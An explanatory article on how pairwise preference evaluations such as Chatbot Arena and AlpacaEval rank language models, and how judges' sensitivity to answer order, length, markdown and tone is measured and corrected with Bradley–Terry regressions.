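# Nuisance variables beyond length in pairwise preference evaluations of language models

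## Pairwise preference evaluation and its nuisance variables

Pairwise preference evaluation is a method of comparing language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A judge reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A simple statistical model then turns many such verdicts into a ranking. Developers rely on the method because most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a cover letter or an explanation of inflation, has no single correct answer.

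But judges respond to more than content. They may favor an answer because it appears first, uses headings and bold text, sounds confident, or compliments the user. Statisticians call such influences nuisance variables. How well a leaderboard ranking reflects the quality of a model's answers depends on how strong these influences are and which ones an evaluator can adjust for.

### From prompt to vote

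The best-known pairwise preference evaluation is Chatbot Arena, a public website that LMSYS, an academic research group, opened in 2023. The project later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a comparison works. A visitor types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without their names. The visitor votes for one of them, or presses "tie" or "both are bad," and anyone who can't decide may keep chatting before voting. The names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after people know the names do not count toward the ranking. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

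Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of answers because thousands of strangers will not share a grading rubric. One person may give an answer seven out of ten where another would give it nine, but all of them can say which of two answers they prefer. However, a vote records only which answer won, not whether voters preferred it for its accuracy, its tone or a tidy table.

People are also slow and expensive, so other judges often replace them. One substitute is a model judge, a language model prompted to compare two answers. AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic benchmark, uses a model judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The model under test answers 805 fixed instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline model's answer and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is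 better. The average of those probabilities is the model's win rate.

The other substitute is a reward model, which learns from past preferences to give any single answer a score. To compare two answers, one subtracts their scores. In July 2026 Arena began using a reward model trained on millions of its own votes to rank new models within an hour of release. Arena's *AutoEval scores* reports that the resulting rankings correlate above 0.98 with those from live human votes, and that the reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose model judges such as GPT-5. If voters prefer answers with bold type, a reward model that predicts their votes this closely will probably score those answers higher too, so close agreement with human votes can't show that a judge ignores presentation.

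Verdicts are used for both ranking and training, and a judge's quirks do different damage in each. In ranking, an evaluator tallies the verdicts into win rates or scores, so a quirk distorts the ranking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on the verdicts scores a language model's draft answers, and training pushes the language model toward whatever scores well, so it learns the quirk. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies both uses together, since the same preferences can serve either. Sometimes they serve both. In 2026, Arena used five million of its pairwise votes, along with explicit rubrics, to train an open image generator, which then reached second place on Arena's own live image leaderboard.

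### The Bradley–Terry model

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking, because models face different opponents and different numbers of them. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength, written β, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal strengths give a difference of zero and a probability of one half. Turned around, the formula reads

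ln [P / (1 − P)] = β_A − β_B,

so the gap in strength between two models is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, or "log-odds" for short. Only gaps matter. Adding the same amount to every β changes no prediction, and the zero point is therefore arbitrary.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model is an ordinary logistic regression. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the column of the left-hand model, −1 in the column of the right-hand model and 0 everywhere else. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The fitted strengths are those that make the observed votes most probable. Chatbot Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that it switched to Bradley–Terry that December because released language models, unlike chess players, mostly stay the same, so the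 order of the votes should not matter.

If model A beats model B in 57% of their comparisons, the odds are 57 to 43, or about 1.33, and their natural logarithm is 0.28. Leaderboards report this on the Elo scale used in chess, where 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, and 0.28 units are about 49 points. Arena also adds 1,000 to every score. The rescaling is "purely cosmetic," as Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil write in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. A 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%, and a 100-point lead to 64%.

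An influence that turns even matches into 57% wins, a gain of 49 points, can move a model several places because scores near the top of a leaderboard are close together. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which publishes the code behind the rankings, includes a sample leaderboard fitted to votes from 2025. The second-place model has 1,098 points and the tenth-place model has 1,061, so a 49-point gain would lift the tenth model past eight competitors.

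The Bradley–Terry formula has a coefficient, β, for each model but no terms for an answer's appearance or its position on the screen. If a model's answers win partly because of neat formatting, the regression includes that advantage in the model's β. An influence that affects all models alike mostly makes the votes noisier, while one tied to a particular model's habits raises or lowers that model's β. The remedy is to add terms for these influences, and Arena gives the ease of doing so as one of its reasons for using Bradley–Terry.

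### What makes a variable a nuisance

The term "nuisance variable" comes from the design of experiments. *Randomized block designs*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, uses "nuisance factor" for anything that can change a measurement but is not the experimenter's main interest, such as the room temperature or which operator prepared the sample. In preference evaluation, a nuisance variable is a property of the answers or of the comparison that affects the verdict but is not part of what the evaluation is meant to measure.

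To apply that definition, evaluators have to measure whether a feature such as numbered lists wins votes, and then decide whether it should, given what the evaluation is for. Suppose a person asks how to change a bicycle tire. Numbered steps help that person keep their place while working, so if the evaluation is meant to find the more useful assistant, the list is part of the answer's merit. If the evaluation is meant to find out which model knows more about bicycles, the list is a nuisance variable, because a model can number its steps and still get them wrong.

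A numbered list can look more thorough than a sentence without containing anything more. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, one answer names three benefits of exercise in a sentence, and the other gives much the same three as a numbered list.

*Does style matter?*, in which LMSYS first adjusted its rankings for formatting, concedes that what counts as a confounder, a variable that muddies the comparison of interest, is "to some extent up to our interpretation." In July 2026, Arena went further and wrote, "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do." Its narrower concern is that a stylish answer can hide plain errors. This view seems right for a chat product, where communicating well is part of the job, but less so when a developer cites the same votes as evidence that a model has become more honest or more accurate.

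Even after the purpose is settled, it is harder still to distinguish features that merely accompany quality from those that help produce it. A strong model may habitually put key terms in bold, but removing the bold leaves the answer just as correct. In contrast, a model that writes out its reasoning on a math problem gives a longer answer and is more likely to get it right, so cutting the reasoning for brevity may make the answer worse. LMSYS raises this case as a caveat to its own adjustment.

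The two situations can look identical in a record of votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer had list-style structure, human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Between two models, that rate would amount to a lead of about 111 Elo points. The figure is equally consistent with annotators liking lists and with annotators not caring about lists but choosing better answers that happened to use them. More votes of the same kind would not necessarily show which explanation is right.

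### The precedent of length

Length was the first presentation feature that a major benchmark systematically corrected for. On AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. They fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of each instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. This narrowed the range of win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6% and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models in the comparison some of that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). However, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports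 that changing the length instructions still moved one small model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29%. Dubois and colleagues pointed out that the regression could include a term for any other measurable bias. Later in 2024, LMSYS added terms for markdown headings, bold phrases and lists, under the name style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records terms added in May 2026 for an answer's position on the screen and for a model that shares a maker with the earlier turns of the conversation.

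### Regression, paired renderings and trusted labels

Evidence about nuisance variables comes from three kinds of study, which address slightly different questions. Regression on observed votes, the approach just described, uses existing comparisons to estimate how strongly each feature is associated with winning. Its great advantage is realism, since the prompts are ones that people wanted answered and the votes are often the same ones that make up the leaderboard. Its weakness is that the features were not assigned at random. Models that use more bold type differ from the others in many ways, and the regression can adjust only for the differences that researchers measured.

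A paired rendering gets around this by showing the judge the same content in two presentations. This is a form of blocking, in which experimenters hold the nuisance variable constant or vary it on purpose instead of hoping that it averages out. The usual summary is the skew rate, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with more of the feature. Experimenters can delete markdown symbols without changing any words, but flattery and jargon require a rewrite. Bharadwaj and colleagues have a language model rewrite each answer to add the feature and then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions are machine-edited. The rewriting can still add content. In their illustration of added length, the short answer is that exercise reduces stress, while the long one also includes references to thirty minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A judge who prefers the long version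 might be rewarding either padding or information. Bharadwaj and colleagues also have three human raters judge each pair in a sample, and they use the human skew rate as the standard for a model judge or reward model, because people may have some reason to like the feature, in which case the target differs from one half.

Comparison with trusted labels checks the judge's verdicts against a standard independent of the judge's taste, such as a fact-check or a known correct answer. This is the most direct way to find out whether attractive presentation is winning votes for wrong answers. Arena's factuality ranking of July 2026 is one example. Its software splits each answer into claims and keeps those that a web search could verify. Search agents, calibrated against annotations that Arena had already verified, then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Across roughly 130,000 text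 comparisons, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much people liked a model and how factual it was.

The labels are only as reliable as the agents that produce them, and they cover only one aspect of quality, accuracy. A model that avoids saying anything informative has a perfect accuracy record because it makes no false claims, but people seldom vote for it.

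## The order in which two answers are shown

Answer order is the easiest nuisance variable to study, because an evaluator can swap two answers without changing a word of either. Order affects many model judges, sometimes enough to reverse the result of a comparison. To correct for this, evaluators can judge every pair in both orders or estimate the order effect and subtract it, though the two methods give somewhat different results.

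### Reversed verdicts in 2023

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, showed three model judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. To make the pairs, they had GPT-3.5 respond twice to the opening question of each of MT-Bench's 80 multi-turn questions. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the answer shown first. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56%, so part of its inconsistency came from the label "Assistant A." Most of its remaining inconsistent verdicts favored the second answer.

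Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that an evaluator could change which of two systems won by changing the order of their answers. They compared ChatGPT with Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, on 80 questions and used ChatGPT as the judge. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second, even though the prompt told the judge to ignore the order. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 51.3% when its answers came first and 23.8% when they came second.

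The direction of the effect also varied. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which had favored the first answer in the MT-Bench test but favored the second here. The two teams used different questions and prompts. Zheng and colleagues asked the model for a verdict, while Wang and colleagues asked it to score each answer out of ten.

Order mattered most when the answers were close in quality. GPT-4's verdict changed with the order on 46% of the questions when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 5% when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern in later research. This is a problem for leaderboards, because close comparisons usually decide the top places.

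### Judging both orders

Zheng and colleagues proposed a cautious remedy. The evaluator asks the judge to compare two answers, then swaps their order and asks again. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and if the verdicts disagree, the evaluator records a tie. Researchers still use this rule. For example, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* applied it in October 2026 to compare versions of a system that looks up documents before answering.

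Two variations are common. An evaluator with many comparisons can show each pair once, in random order, and let the effect average out. An evaluator whose judge gives numerical scores can average each answer's scores across the two orders, as Wang and colleagues did. They compared the results with the majority view of three human annotators. Six judgments in a single random order agreed with the humans 55.6% of the time for ChatGPT and 60.9% for GPT-4. Three judgments in each order, also six in total, raised agreement to 58.7% and 62.5%, a gain of only one to three of the 80 questions.

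Calling every disagreement a tie can also make a judge less accurate. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the rule with five model judges. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, agreement with human labels rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, agreement fell for all five judges, by as much as 11 points for GPT-4o. The results differ because humans had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a tie could be the right answer there. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, so the rule discards the correct verdict that a self-contradicting judge gives in one of the two orders.

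Calling a tie when the two orders give different winners does less damage to a ranking, because a leaderboard usually counts a tie as half a win. If the judge must always pick a winner, an answer scores 1 for winning in both orders, one half for winning in only one, and 0 for losing in both, which is the average of its two results. Randomizing which answer appears first gives the same average over many comparisons. These methods therefore all estimate the same win rate, that of a model that appears first in half of its comparisons.

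### Estimating the order effect

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, argue that this share is a distorted measure of what the judge prefers. They instead add an order term to the Bradley–Terry model, an extension that statisticians have used since the 1970s. Write s for a model's strength, the earlier β, and logit P for the log-odds. Then

logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j + b when i appears first,

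logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j − b when i appears second.

Each judge has its own b, which is positive if the judge leans toward the first answer and negative if it leans toward the second.

Suppose that a judge's true preference for the better of two answers is a gap of 1, and that its order term is b = 1.36. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated this order term for Claude Opus 4.8 in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*

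- When the better answer comes first, the log-odds are 1 + 1.36 = 2.36, and it wins 91% of the time.
- When the better answer comes second, the log-odds are 1 − 1.36 = −0.36, and it wins 41% of the time.

The average win rate is 66%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit converts this into a gap of ln (0.662 / 0.338), or about 0.67, which is a third too small. On the Elo scale, the estimated lead is 117 points instead of 174.

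The gap shrinks because percentages have a ceiling. With no order effect, the better answer would win 73% of the time. Appearing first adds only 18 points to that, while appearing second takes away 32, so the two effects don't cancel. They do cancel on the log-odds scale, where the average of 2.36 and −0.36 is 1, the true gap, and half their difference is 1.36, the order term.

Cai and colleagues prove that, under their statistical model, averaging the percentages never changes which of two language models is ahead. But it does not shrink all gaps by the same proportion. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. With the same judge, averaging turns each gap of 1 into 0.67 and the gap of 2 into 1.45. The two smaller gaps now add up to about 1.35 instead of 1.45, so no single set of strengths fits all three results exactly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this misfit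 may be small in practice. The shrinkage matters more when an evaluator compares judges, because a strong order effect will make a judge's preferences look weaker than they are.

#### When the data can reveal an order effect

An evaluation can identify an order effect only if differences in model strength can't produce the same results. Suppose an evaluator compares every new model with one baseline model and always shows the baseline first. If the baseline wins often, it may be a strong model or it may be benefiting from its position, and more comparisons with the baseline first can't distinguish the two explanations.

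Cai and colleagues prove that the data must meet two conditions. First, the comparisons must link all the models, either directly or through other models. Second, at least one closed loop of comparisons must have order effects that don't cancel. The shortest such loop is one pair that the judge sees in both orders.

A longer loop also works. Suppose that A always appears before B, B before C, and C before A. Going around the loop, the gaps in strength must add up to zero:

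(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0.

The log-odds that the first answer wins therefore add up to 3b across the three pairs. If the first answer wins 80% of the time in every pair, strengths alone cannot explain the results, because A would have to be stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A. An order term b of about 1.39 can explain them. But if A and C always appear first and B and D always appear second, the order effects cancel around every loop, so b is not identified.

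An evaluator who controls the order can easily meet these conditions. Formatting is harder to deal with, because Xu and colleagues prove that ordinary comparisons can't separate a fixed presentation feature from quality.

#### How well the order term performs

Cai and colleagues tested their method on about 9,900 pairs of answers that already had human preference labels, drawn from the benchmarks Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. They showed the pairs in both orders to 21 model judges, 18 of them open-weight, and collected over 410,000 judgments. They left out ties, which made up about 7% of the total, and report that counting them as half wins led to the same broad conclusions. The estimated order effects varied widely in size and direction across judges.

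They then took the five most order-sensitive judges and discarded 95% of the swapped judgments, so that the same model in each pair was nearly always shown first. A simpler fit, which pooled the judges and ignored order, became much worse at predicting held-out human votes. The fits with an order term stayed stable, both here and when the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content.

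These results strongly support using the order term when the orders are unbalanced, as in PandaLM's original data. The case is weaker when an evaluator already has every pair in both orders, because averaging over the two orders then preserves the ranking of any two models. Using the order term also means assuming that a judge's lean is the same for every pair of models. When Cai and colleagues let the lean vary in a simulation, the typical error in their estimate of b rose from 0.04 to 0.11, still far below the error of 0.68 from assuming no order effect.

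Correcting for order does not remove a judge's other preferences. Xu and colleagues measured the share of the five best answers in a set that each judge's ranking recovered. Across five judges that favored elaborate wording, the average was 61% with or without a majority vote over both orders.

### Conflicting estimates in 2026

Estimates of how much order affects recent judges differ widely. Soumik tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, and found a bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Soumik called this negligible and suggested that better instruction tuning, the training that teaches models to follow instructions, had largely removed the problem. Xu and colleagues estimated order terms ranging from −2.40 to +1.74 across fifteen judges. The table lists ten of these judges, with the chance that each would pick the first of two answers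 it otherwise rated equally.

| Judge | Order term b | Chance of picking the first answer | Answer sets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | 21% | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 30% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.31 | 42% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | +0.01 | 50% | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | 51% | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 72% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 80% | 1 |
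| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | 81% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +1.74 | 85% | 5 |

The two studies tested different things. Soumik showed each judge 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed it to declare a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, so a judge that always declared a tie would score zero. Xu and colleagues used pairs of differing overviews of the Moon, each assembled from six true or false statements. The judge had to reply with a single letter, A or B, and could not declare a tie.

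Results from 2023 suggest that it matters a great deal whether the two answers are identical or merely similar. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie when the answers were identical. Those judges included Claude-v1, which favored the first answer in 75% of the pairs that were only similar. Soumik's test would have given Claude-v1 a bias of zero. A judge can easily detect that two texts are the same, so its verdict on them is no evidence of how it treats texts that differ.

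Soumik's results on MT-Bench, where the answers do differ, are consistent with this. Judging both orders and counting disagreements as ties raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the judge, so a substantial number of verdicts changed when the order was swapped. Soumik calls this "position sensitivity" and distinguishes it from bias, because a judge may be inconsistent without favoring either position. But for some judges, one position lost more wins than the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's wins for the first answer fell from 214 to 180, while its wins for the second fell only from 174 to 166. A bias toward the first answer would produce this pattern, although the difference between the two drops is only 26 of 400 pairs.

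Identical answers and the option of a tie therefore probably explain why Soumik's figures are so close to zero. They may not explain the whole disagreement, since neither study varied the two conditions separately and only Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both. That model's position effect seems to be small with different answers too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on MT-Bench, counting verdicts from both orders. The first position's win rate was within 0.2 percentage points of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points away from 50% for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

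Reasoning before answering may also reduce the effect. *Reliability without Validity* found less order bias in reasoning models and in the most capable models. In the study by Xu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek-V4 models could reason first, and their order terms were between −0.31 and +0.01. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered without extended thinking. The order terms were around +1.4 for Opus and Sonnet, but close to zero for Haiku. Soumik's data offer little support for the idea either, since swapping the answers added about as many ties when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning as when it didn't.

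A judge's estimated order term does not always carry over from one task to another. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated order terms on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Its values for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 and −0.11, are fairly close to the −0.84 and −0.08 that Xu and colleagues found. But for Claude Haiku 4.5 it found −2.35, so the judge would pick the first of two equal answers only 9% of the time, compared with 51% on the Moon overviews. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, the opposite direction from the other two studies. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the order term using the same prompt and the same kind of answers as the evaluation itself, rather than subtract a published value.

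A large order term does not necessarily distort a ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both recovered all five best answers without any correction, because Xu and colleagues had every pair judged in both orders. Order can distort a ranking when each pair is shown only once, in an order that depends on which model wrote which answer.

### Reward models and human voters

A reward model has no order effect because it scores each answer separately. Developers can train a model judge to be less sensitive to order. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a method that rewards the judge for a correct verdict and for giving the same verdict in both orders.

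The largest body of evidence on human voters suggests that order hardly matters to them. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes, excluding ties, from Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena. The answer labeled A won 49.94% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half (p = 0.67). Its win rate ranged from 49.6% to 50.7% across the site's four ways of pairing models. If the votes are independent, a sample of this size is large enough to detect an average advantage of more than about three Elo points for either position.

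People may differ from model judges because they see both answers side by side and can look back and forth. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the order effect in model judges came from the models' training data or from their processing text left to right. They also noted that researchers had found position biases in other kinds of human decisions.

Zilinskas and colleagues describe the even split in the Compar:IA data as consistent with the "balanced construction" of the published dataset. If the balancing involved reassigning which answer counts as A, the split would be weak evidence about the effect of screen position. An average near half could also hide some voters who favor the left-hand answer and others who favor the right. These habits would not help any particular model as long as each model appears equally often on both sides.

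## Chatbot Arena's control for markdown, emoji and sentiment

Chatbot Arena can balance position by showing each model equally often on the left and on the right, but it can't balance formatting this way because each model has its own formatting style. To control for formatting, LMSYS began in August 2024 to estimate its effect on votes and remove that effect from the models' scores. It did so because GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked surprisingly high, and the Claude models ranked lower than anecdotal experience suggested they should.

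### The August 2024 regression

LMSYS counted four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), its markdown headers, its bold phrases and its lists. Markdown is the notation that chat sites turn into visible formatting, such as asterisks around a phrase to make it bold. For each feature, LMSYS calculated

(A − B) / (A + B),

where A is the count for the left-hand answer and B the count for the right-hand one. The result lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. AlpacaEval's length correction works differently. It divides the gap in length by the typical gap and then flattens very large values, so a gap of 20 tokens counts the same for short and long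 answers.

The formula works better for length than for formatting. Comparing one bold phrase with none gives a value of 1, as does comparing thirty with none, but comparing thirty with twenty gives only 0.2. The value therefore depends much more on whether only one answer uses bold than on how much bold it uses. In their French replication, Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference in counts instead, so their coefficients are not directly comparable with those of LMSYS.

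LMSYS next standardized each feature, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies between comparisons. With z for the standardized differences, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

ln [P / (1 − P)] = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Each γ is a style coefficient. The regression estimates the strengths and style coefficients together. The strengths then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

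A style coefficient is a change in log-odds, so raising e to that power gives the change in the odds of winning. The length coefficient was 0.249, and e^0.249 is about 1.28. An answer that is one standard deviation ahead on length therefore has 28% higher odds of winning than the models' strengths alone would predict. It would win 56% of the time between two equally strong models, an advantage of 43 Elo points. The number of extra tokens this takes depends on how much the length difference varies across the votes. If one standard deviation were 0.25, an answer of 500 tokens would be one standard deviation ahead of an answer of 300.

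Suppose model A beats model B in 57% of their comparisons, a raw lead of 49 points. If A's answers are usually one standard deviation longer than B's and otherwise similar in format, length accounts for about 43 of those points, leaving an adjusted lead of about 6.

The regression can separate style from strength only because each model's style varies. If model A's answers were longer than every rival's by the same amount on every prompt, the effect of A's length could not be distinguished from the effect of its strength. In practice, the difference in length varies, and the regression estimates the length coefficient from how A's win rate changes with it. But A's unusually long answers may also be unusually good, in which case the regression attributes to length some votes that were due to content.

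### Why the markdown coefficients shrink

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, once with all four features, once with markdown alone and once with length alone. The table gives the style coefficients and, in parentheses, the corresponding change in the odds of winning.

| Feature | All four features | Markdown only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 (+28%) | – | 0.267 (+31%) |
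| Lists | 0.031 (+3%) | 0.111 (+12%) | – |
| Headers | 0.024 (+2%) | 0.044 (+4%) | – |
| Bold | 0.019 (+2%) | 0.056 (+6%) | – |

An answer that is one standard deviation ahead on all three markdown features gains 37 Elo points in the markdown-only regression and 13 when the regression also includes length. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and markdown was secondary.

The markdown coefficients shrink because formatted answers also tend to be longer. When the regression has no term for length, the markdown terms pick up some of its effect. In an ordinary linear regression, the amount is exact:

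list coefficient without length = list coefficient with length + (length coefficient × d),

where d is how many standard deviations longer an answer tends to be for each extra standard deviation of lists, given the same headers and bold. The rule holds approximately for a logistic regression with coefficients this small. Putting in the published values gives 0.111 = 0.031 + 0.249d, so d is about 0.32. In other words, a fairly modest tendency for answers with more lists to be longer would be enough to more than triple the list coefficient.

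The coefficient of 0.031 measures only how much lists help when two answers are equally long. Breaking an explanation into bullet points often makes it longer, and the coefficient excludes any votes won by that extra length, so voters may still prefer lists. LMSYS's measure of markdown may also have favored length, since the formula distinguishes finely between different lengths but poorly between light and heavy formatting.

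### Which models moved

Controlling for style changed the order of several well-known models. The 2024 rankings allowed ties, so several models could share a place.

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | All four | Hard prompts, raw to adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 to 3 |
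| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 to 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 to 7 |

Grok-2-mini fell the furthest, from sixth place to eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth, and controlling for markdown alone raised it to eighth. Length has by far the largest coefficient, but a model's adjustment also depends on how much its answers differ from those of other models. Claude 3 Opus presumably used much less markdown than other models while writing answers of more ordinary length. The markdown coefficients are also larger when length is left out, which raises a plainly formatted model's score more.

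After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell and most of the Claude models rose, which fits LMSYS's initial impression that the raw ranking was wrong about these models. This isn't independent evidence that the adjusted ranking is more accurate, because that impression prompted the analysis, and LMSYS's post compares the new ranking with the old one rather than with any outside measure of quality.

### Adding emoji and sentiment

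By April 2025, LMArena had noticed that newer models sounded more emotional, and it extended the regression to check whether this helped them. It added each answer's emoji count and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read the whole conversation and labeled the tone very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. LMArena instructed it to classify only the chatbot's manner, ignoring the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, excited or encouraging, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" covered anger, sarcasm and strong dismissiveness.

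These definitions don't completely separate tone from helpfulness. A dismissive answer may lose because it sounds unpleasant or because it doesn't properly address the question. LMArena also didn't report any comparison of the model's labels with human readers' judgments.

The next table gives the coefficients from the full regression and from a second one that left out length and markdown.

| Feature | Full regression | Without length and markdown |
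|---|---|---|
| Very positive | +0.0285 | +0.0419 |
| Positive | +0.0146 | +0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | +0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

In the full regression, the length coefficient was 0.2381, close to its 2024 value, and the coefficients for headers, lists and bold were 0.0290, 0.0201 and 0.0135. Tone therefore mattered about as much as markdown and far less than length. Most of the tone coefficients are smaller in the full regression, probably because enthusiastic answers also differ from neutral ones in length and formatting. A similar overlap probably explains why the markdown coefficients shrank in 2024.

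Emoji had almost no association with winning. Their coefficient of −0.0039 is equivalent to less than one Elo point per standard deviation. But both regressions controlled for tone, and emoji often accompany an enthusiastic tone, so these figures can't show whether adding emoji wins votes by making an answer seem friendlier.

Adjusting for tone and emoji as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for expressive answers, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, whose answers are more subdued.

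#### Win rates between tones

LMArena also published the share of votes that answers in one tone won against answers in another. Each row shows how often the tone on the left beat each tone at the top.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
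| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a 98-point Elo lead between two models. This figure overstates the effect of tone because it doesn't account for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. The regression controls for both, and its coefficients imply a much smaller advantage. If 60% of answers were neutral and 10% very positive, and LMArena standardized the labels in the same way as the other features, a very positive answer would have an advantage of about 18 points over a neutral one, or a win rate of just under 53%. The exact figure depends on how common each tone was, but most of the 98-point gap probably comes from other differences between very positive and neutral answers.

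Very negative answers did surprisingly well, beating neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65%. LMArena suggests this is probably because some users ask for harshness, with prompts such as "Roast me." A chatbot that softens the insults or declines doesn't give these users what they asked for. This would explain why the coefficient is near zero for very negative answers but lowest for mildly negative ones, though LMArena did not test the explanation by removing such prompts.

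If the explanation is right, using one coefficient per tone is a limitation. Sarcasm is part of a good answer to "Roast me" but a defect in an answer about a tax return. The regression averages over both kinds of prompt, so its adjustment can be wrong for each.

### The randomized trials LMSYS planned

LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational, and it planned to run "prospective randomized trials" of length, markdown and other features. To test markdown, Arena could randomly assign voters to see an answer with its formatting or the same words as plain text.

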